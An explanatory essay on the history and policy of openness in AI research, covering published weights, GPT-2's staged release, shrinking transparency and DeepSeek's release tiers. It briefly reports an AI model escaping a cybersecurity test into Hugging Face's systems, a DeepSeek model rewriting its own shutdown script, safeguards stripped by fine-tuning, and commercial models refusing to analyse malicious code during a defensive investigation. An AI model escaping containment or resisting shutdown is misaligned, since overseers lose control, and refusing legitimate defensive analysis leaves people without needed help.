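Publishing a method lets other researchers test it, criticise it and build on it, and nobody can take it back. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later. If someone later finds a flaw in a method, its inventors can publish a warning, but every team that uses the method has to fix the flaw in its own systems.

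Published code lets researchers repeat an experiment and find mistakes that the paper doesn't mention. Code is also easier to correct than papers or weights, because its maintainers can issue a new version that many users will install. But a new version of a training program doesn't change the networks already trained with the old one.

Published weights let researchers look inside the trained system. A network that multiplies its input by 0.5 and then by 5 gives the same answer to every input as one that multiplies by 2.5 and then by 1, so researchers can tell the two apart only by reading the weights. They can also change one weight and see what happens, which is how they test many claims about features and circuits.

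A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off for everyone, the way Microsoft did with Tay. It can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone replace the old one.

Open-weight models are also less open than the common label "open source" suggests. Their developers don't usually release the training data or code, as Hall (2026) explains in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Outsiders can inspect the finished network but can't check how it was trained.

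### How open publication became normal

In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned together. In their letter, which Jordan (2001) circulated and *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* reproduces, they objected that access cost $1,050 a year for a university and $120 for an individual, and that none of this money went to authors. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who all later became prominent for warning about the risks of AI. They recommended the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which was free online and let authors keep their copyright. They argued about cost and reach, and did not discuss what the published methods might do.

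The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded the preprint server arXiv in 1991. By the mid-2010s, machine learning researchers routinely posted papers there before any journal had reviewed them. Anyone could read the papers for free, and a new method could reach other laboratories within days.

Openly publishing code took longer to catch on than openly publishing papers. Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007), in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, argued that the field wasn't using the full potential of its powerful algorithms because researchers didn't share their implementations, which made the software hard to use and left different programs working badly together. They wanted journals to review software and publish short articles about it, to give researchers a reason to release it. JMLR opened a software track the same year. Someone who had helped plan it explained in Earning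 My Turns' *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007) that resources follow academic recognition, so programmers needed something that others could cite.

Shared frameworks then removed much of the remaining work. Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, carries out backpropagation automatically for any network the user describes. Caffe, an earlier framework, came with a "Model Zoo" of trained networks, so a researcher could download a working image recogniser and fine-tune it for a new task.

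Open code also helped models that people can read. The free library scikit-learn, described in a 2011 JMLR paper, includes decision trees and other simple models. Sharing trained weights, however, probably widened the lead that deep networks already had. An image network that has learned to detect edges and textures is useful for many other image tasks, whereas a short decision tree for pneumonia patients is little help with anything else.

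Companies published partly because it helped them recruit. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), noted that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work and posted it online. Researchers preferred employers who let them publish, because publications build a reputation, and the most capable young researchers had the most to gain. Even Apple, known for its secrecy, announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish.

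The norm of publishing openly was still strong in 2018, when thousands of researchers refused to submit work to a planned machine learning journal from the publisher of *Nature* because it would charge readers. According to AI News' *AI researchers boycott science journal* (2018), many in the field believed that open research also helped make AI safe. A laboratory that kept its methods secret would have had trouble hiring.

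### Bostrom on racing and outside scrutiny

Bostrom thought openness was probably good in the short term, because it spread useful technology at little cost. He was more worried about its effect on very advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the leader.

If developers can add a necessary control method only after the rest of a system is complete, and adding it takes six months, a developer with a year's lead can do this and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead has to choose between the control method and the lead. The same applies to a safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

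Having more developers also makes it more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty. Bostrom added that laboratories working from the same published code might all have the same flaw. Mobileye's safety calculation has a similar weakness, because a shared fault can disable several safeguards at once.

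On the other hand, he argued that outsiders might be especially useful for safety. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what a system can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about the second. He also speculated that groups working loosely together in the open might build more modular systems, though he considered this too uncertain to give it much weight.

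Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and a project's goals in any case. For scientific results and source code, he saw a case for starting open and closing later, because information released early would have spread anyway by the time it became dangerous. But if developers can stop sharing whenever they like, their early openness doesn't guarantee that anyone else will benefit from advanced AI. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers already disagreed about this, and many people feared concentrating so much power in a few hands.

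The leading American companies started out fairly open and then became more closed, and competition hasn't stopped them from pausing. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. These delays are shorter than the six months in Bostrom's example, so they are only a mild test of his argument.

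### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that worked on AI alignment theory, went much further in November 2018. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) introduced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that most results would stay internal unless the institute decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was concerned that an insight that makes advanced AI easier to align might also make it easier to build.

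Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the group's silence would be useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

MIRI's experiment with keeping results private has produced little data. MIRI moved away from that research programme and by 2024 had made policy and communications its main focus. Outsiders have seen too few of the private results to judge whether publishing them would have helped or done harm. By keeping them private, MIRI also gave up the outside criticism that Bostrom considered the main safety benefit of openness.

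### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but said it would not release the trained weights because it was concerned about malicious uses (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It published a much smaller version instead, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Over the next nine months it released larger versions, ending in November with the full model of 1.5 billion weights. *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits of each version.

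Critics objected to the decision for several reasons. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, other researchers could not fully verify or replicate the results. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights would not stop a determined attacker. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against them.

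The Gradient, an online magazine, published both *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and a defence of the company, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. The latter argued that fake media was easier than ever to produce and that developers had to consider how people might misuse a model before releasing it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the teaching organisation fast.ai, made the case for release because that side had received less careful attention, but didn't claim to know which side was right.

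When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The danger may have been small from the start, or the delay may have helped, and the outcome is consistent with both. Other developers showed some restraint for a time. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that Hugging Face decided not to release a large conversational model, and that the makers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles for research on detecting them, held back its larger versions. But staging a release only postpones the loss of control. Once the full model was out, OpenAI could not withdraw it, just as it couldn't have if it had released everything in February.

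### Who gains from a publication

OpenAI borrowed "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw warns the software's maker first and the public later. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the analogy between computer security and AI holds.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and computers install it automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Detection helps only partly. When Grover's developers removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

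Shevlane and Dafoe argued that a publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but couldn't have discovered it. In an invented example, 1,000 groups might misuse a model. Twenty could work out the method themselves, 100 could rebuild the model from a paper, 300 could do so with the code, and 900 could run the finished weights. Publishing the paper would let 80 more groups use the model, adding the code would let in another 200, and adding the weights another 600. The example follows their reasoning that weights matter most to people who can't afford to train a model.

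Researchers often defend a release by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this excuse and advised researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out other benefits of openness, such as letting outsiders see what laboratories are working on.

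They also considered accidents, which are closer to the problem of control. If a model behaves badly without anyone intending it to, the main remedy is to fix the model, and its developers can delay publication until they have. This works only for faults they find before release.

### Secrecy after 2023

The best-known break with the old norm came in March 2023, when OpenAI left the model's size, design, training data, training method and computing budget out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Other leading developers also began disclosing less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also changed some of the criteria.

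A developer that keeps a model closed can still correct or withdraw it, restrict what users do, and add safeguards as new risks appear. But outsiders have to take much more on trust. Kaplan credited algorithms with most of Anthropic's recent progress without saying which ones. METR's reviewers relied on an internal version of Anthropic's risk report, parts of which the public can't see. OpenAI showed users of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, a summary of its chain of thought instead of the full text. DeepSeek-R1 showed its reasoning and came with public weights, and researchers have since used it repeatedly to test whether such reasoning is faithful.

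Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access to researchers who study defence against cyberattacks, but that academics who study models' offensive abilities find it much harder to get.

### What open models have taught researchers

Much of what researchers know about shared units comes from models whose weights anyone can download. The best-known work on locating and editing facts used GPT-2, which OpenAI had hesitated to release. Hase and colleagues later found a flaw in the reasoning behind that work by testing it on another open model. The comparison of sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of steering a model relied on Google's open Gemma models.

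Results from closed models are harder to check. For example, outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's search for features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Without open weights, interpretability research would probably have depended much more on developers' own staff, and mistakes like the one about locating facts might have lasted longer.

But access to the weights hasn't made large models understandable. GPT-2's weights have been public since 2019, and researchers still can't explain most of what the model does. Open models have also usually been less capable than the best closed ones, so findings about them may not apply to the systems that worry people most.

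An incident in the summer of 2026 complicates the comparison further. An experimental OpenAI model, whose weights were private, broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead, which helped the company understand the attack.

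It is harder to say how much openness contributed to the opacity of today's systems. Publishing the designs of AlexNet and the transformer certainly helped others copy them. But large companies employed people who could probably have found similar methods within a few years, and deep networks kept secret would have been no easier to understand. Openness probably affected how quickly and how widely opaque methods spread more than how opaque they were.

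### Whether safeguards last

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run filters on its servers to check inputs and outputs, but downloaded weights don't include the filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. It did so 12% of the time with the provider's safeguards running and 40% without them.

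Publishing a model's weights also publishes the safeguards trained into them, but anyone who has the weights may be able to undo those safeguards with further training. Hinton and colleagues saw the underlying difficulty in 1986, when they retrained a damaged network on some words and it partly recovered words it had not been retrained on. Developers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. In a study presented in 2025, Qi and colleagues found that such methods could appear durable in one test but fail after small changes to that test.

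Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems more promising. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a model's original training data. The filtering withstood far more additional training on that subject than earlier safeguards had, and it didn't make the model noticeably worse at other things. The model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so filtering is at best one layer of protection. Filtering also works only for knowledge that developers can identify in advance, and it would do little about a general skill such as programming.

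### American companies and Chinese weights

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Its main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The chairs found that businesses chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and effective.

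The chairs compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American telephone networks, and the chairs expected models to be harder to remove. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Finding every adapted copy is much harder than finding a radio on a tower, and replacing the copies can take months.

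The report is also relevant to Bostrom's argument about racing. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A leading developer that stopped for six months to install a control method might therefore have lost its lead in this field to a model that anyone could download. The chairs added that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

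The chairs made 12 recommendations intended to reduce dependence on China. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to require an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. But they also want the United States to build its own open-weight models. Those would be just as hard to recall, although a bill of materials would make them easier to trace.

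Open weights also give the companies that use them some control, although nobody can withdraw every copy at once. Airbnb can stop using its own copy whenever it likes, and the developer can't alter that copy or cut off access to it. Someone who has tested a copy knows that it will stay the same, which makes its behaviour easier to predict.

### DeepSeek's conditions for release

The Chinese government hasn't settled how far it will support open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that in July Xi Jinping called for openness and for "security and controllability" in the same speech. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that tries to combine the two. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, the company will assess downloadable models separately from its online service,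 and will test them without the service's safeguards. It compares each model with its rivals in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, the model falls into one of three tiers:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can release the weights under its standard procedure.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. Release requires further analysis, measures to reduce the risk and approval from an ethics committee.
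- **L3:** It matches or beats the leading closed models. Release also requires documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines.

The first tier relies on the argument that a release adds little risk if an equally capable model is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this a poor rule for a whole field. Each time a developer releases an L2 model, the threshold for L1 rises, so abilities that need the committee's approval one year may need only the standard procedure the next. The red lines should limit this, but ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full safety analysis for the most capable models. Outsiders can test those models only after release, when DeepSeek can no longer withdraw them.
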